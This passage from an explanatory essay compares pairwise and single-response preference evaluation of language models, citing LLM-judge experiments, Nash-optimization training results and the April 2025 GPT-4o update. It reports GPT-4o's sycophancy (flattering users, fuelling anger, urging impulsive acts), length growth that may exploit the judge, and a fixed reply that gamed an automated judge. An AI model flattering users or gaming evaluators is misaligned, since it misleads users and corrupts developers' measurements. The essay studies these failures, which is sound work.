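| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 89% | 70% | 32.5% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 53% | 26% | 35.0% | 51.8% |

Feedback led to more fixes in all four settings, but in three of them the judge more often preferred the revision made without it. (The remaining comparisons were ties.) Some of these choices may be reasonable, because if both revisions fixed the error, the one made without feedback could be better in other ways.

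That can't explain the cases where only the revision with feedback worked. Gemini 3 Flash's revisions included 205 such cases with planted errors, and the judge chose the working revision in 54.6% of them. In 215 cases from real conversations, it did so in only 34.0%. The second figure is less certain, because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automated check of whether a revision had resolved a real complaint.

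The judge chose the original answer over a copy with an added error 97% to 99% of the time, so it could recognize the planted errors when nothing else differed. The revisions differed in many other ways, and those made without feedback contained a larger share of changes to tone, length and formatting. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge favored these stylistic changes over correction of the errors.

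The experiment doesn't show whether comparison caused the mistake, because the judge knew the fix when it checked revisions one at a time but not when it compared them. Another result suggests that knowledge matters. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one had fixed the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time on errors it had fixed without feedback, and 72.2% on errors it had fixed only with feedback. Both groups used the same comparison format, so the format alone can't explain the difference. A fuller test would show the judge the fix during comparisons and hide it when the judge scores revisions separately.

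Whatever the cause, a developer who looked only at win rates would have concluded that user feedback made Gemini's answers worse.

### Flattery without a rival response

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

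The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single response instead of choosing between two. The scale even has a kind of zero point, since a thumbs-down means the user was dissatisfied. Two flattering responses can both get a thumbs-up, so the payoff isn't constant-sum. The ratings still rewarded the wrong behavior, because people sometimes like an agreeable answer that is bad for them. Besides rating responses separately, raters would need to answer a different question, such as whether the advice was sound.

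OpenAI can't say exactly how much the ratings contributed, because the update combined them with several other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and a different use of memories from past conversations. The company also hasn't said what its main reward signal measured. If that signal came from comparisons, comparisons were helping to prevent the problem.

OpenAI also didn't catch the sycophancy in tests before release. It gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it based on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release, even when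 user tests look good.

### Training toward the Nash policy

Direct Nash optimization is a method for approaching the Nash policy. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical version of the method and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

In theory, the method rewards win rates against the current model's output, as self-play does. Estimating those win rates would take many comparisons, so the practical version uses ratings instead. The model writes five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o writes a sixth. GPT-4o then rates all six side by side from 0 to 6, using criteria such as correctness and relevance. DPO trains the model on pairs in which the winner scored at least 5 and the loser usually scored at least two points lower.

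The practical method includes a minimum standard and a measured gap, which the Nash objective lacks. If two painkiller doses both scored below 5, neither could be a winner, so training wouldn't favor the lower dose.

After three rounds, both models won more often against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Measure | Llama, before | Llama, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
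| Win rate | 35.5% | 48.3% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Win rate adjusted for length | 31.7% | 45.3% | 6.8% | 18.4% |
| Average length in characters | 2,237 | 3,786 | 1,375 | 7,506 |

The responses also got higher ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. Between the start of the first round and the start of the third, Llama's average rose from 3.28 to 4.52 and Mistral's from 3.48 to 4.13. But in the Llama run, the average for GPT-4o's own responses fell from 4.86 to 4.26, even though training didn't affect them. Each round used different prompts, and the later ones may have been harder. GPT-4o may also have lowered its ratings of these responses as Llama's improved, since a rater that sees all the responses at once can score them partly relative to each other.

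The extra length could come from the rating step, which had no explicit control for length, or from DPO training, which can widen the gap between two responses by making outputs longer. Chance or small changes in the setup may also matter. Another Llama run with the full method averaged 5,324 characters with almost the same adjusted win rate (43.9%). Tsai and colleagues did not compare responses of equal length, so they can't tell how much of the extra text was useful.

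Using GPT-4o as the judge is another difficulty, because it also supplied example responses, rated the training data and served as the opponent. Language models tend to give higher ratings to text that resembles their own. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the responses instead, the smaller Llama's adjusted win rate rose by 8.4 points rather than 13.6. The difference could mean that GPT-4o rates more accurately or that it gives higher ratings to models that write like it does.

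Tsai and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a program that gave the same specially written reply to every prompt had an adjusted win rate of 86.5% on the same benchmark. The reply couldn't have answered all the questions, so it won by exploiting the judge. Scoring each response separately might not have prevented this, since such scores are often even easier to manipulate.

Tsai and colleagues used no human raters and trained each configuration only once. They also didn't test whether the models had lost other abilities or whether the method handles cyclic preferences well, which is the main theoretical reason for using it. The theory's guarantee applies to a mixture of the models from every round, but they tested each round's model separately. Their results show that the practical method can raise win rates with this judge, but not how well a true Nash policy would serve users.

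### Separating the payoff from the rater

Competition between companies best explains the selective publication of scores and the special version of Maverick. A company benefits from ranking above its rivals whether or not its model has become more useful, and replacing votes with star ratings would leave that incentive in place.

Raters were at least partly responsible for GPT-4o's flattery, since ratings of single responses contributed to it. Raters are probably also responsible for much of the failure to recognize corrections, because the judge did worse on errors it couldn't fix on its own. In both cases, giving raters better information or asking them a better question would help more than changing the scoring format.

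The evidence doesn't establish what caused Maverick's style, the increase in false claims in El and Zou's experiment, or the growth in length during Nash training. To separate the possible causes, researchers could have the same raters, with the same information, judge the same responses in two ways, by comparing them in pairs and by scoring them one at a time. They could then train matched models on the two kinds of data and use an independent check to count each model's errors and harms. A third model, trained on randomly chosen winners, would show how much of the change comes from further training alone.

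Even that experiment might miss the problem in the painkiller example. To observe it, researchers would need prompts for which every available response is bad and the raters know it.
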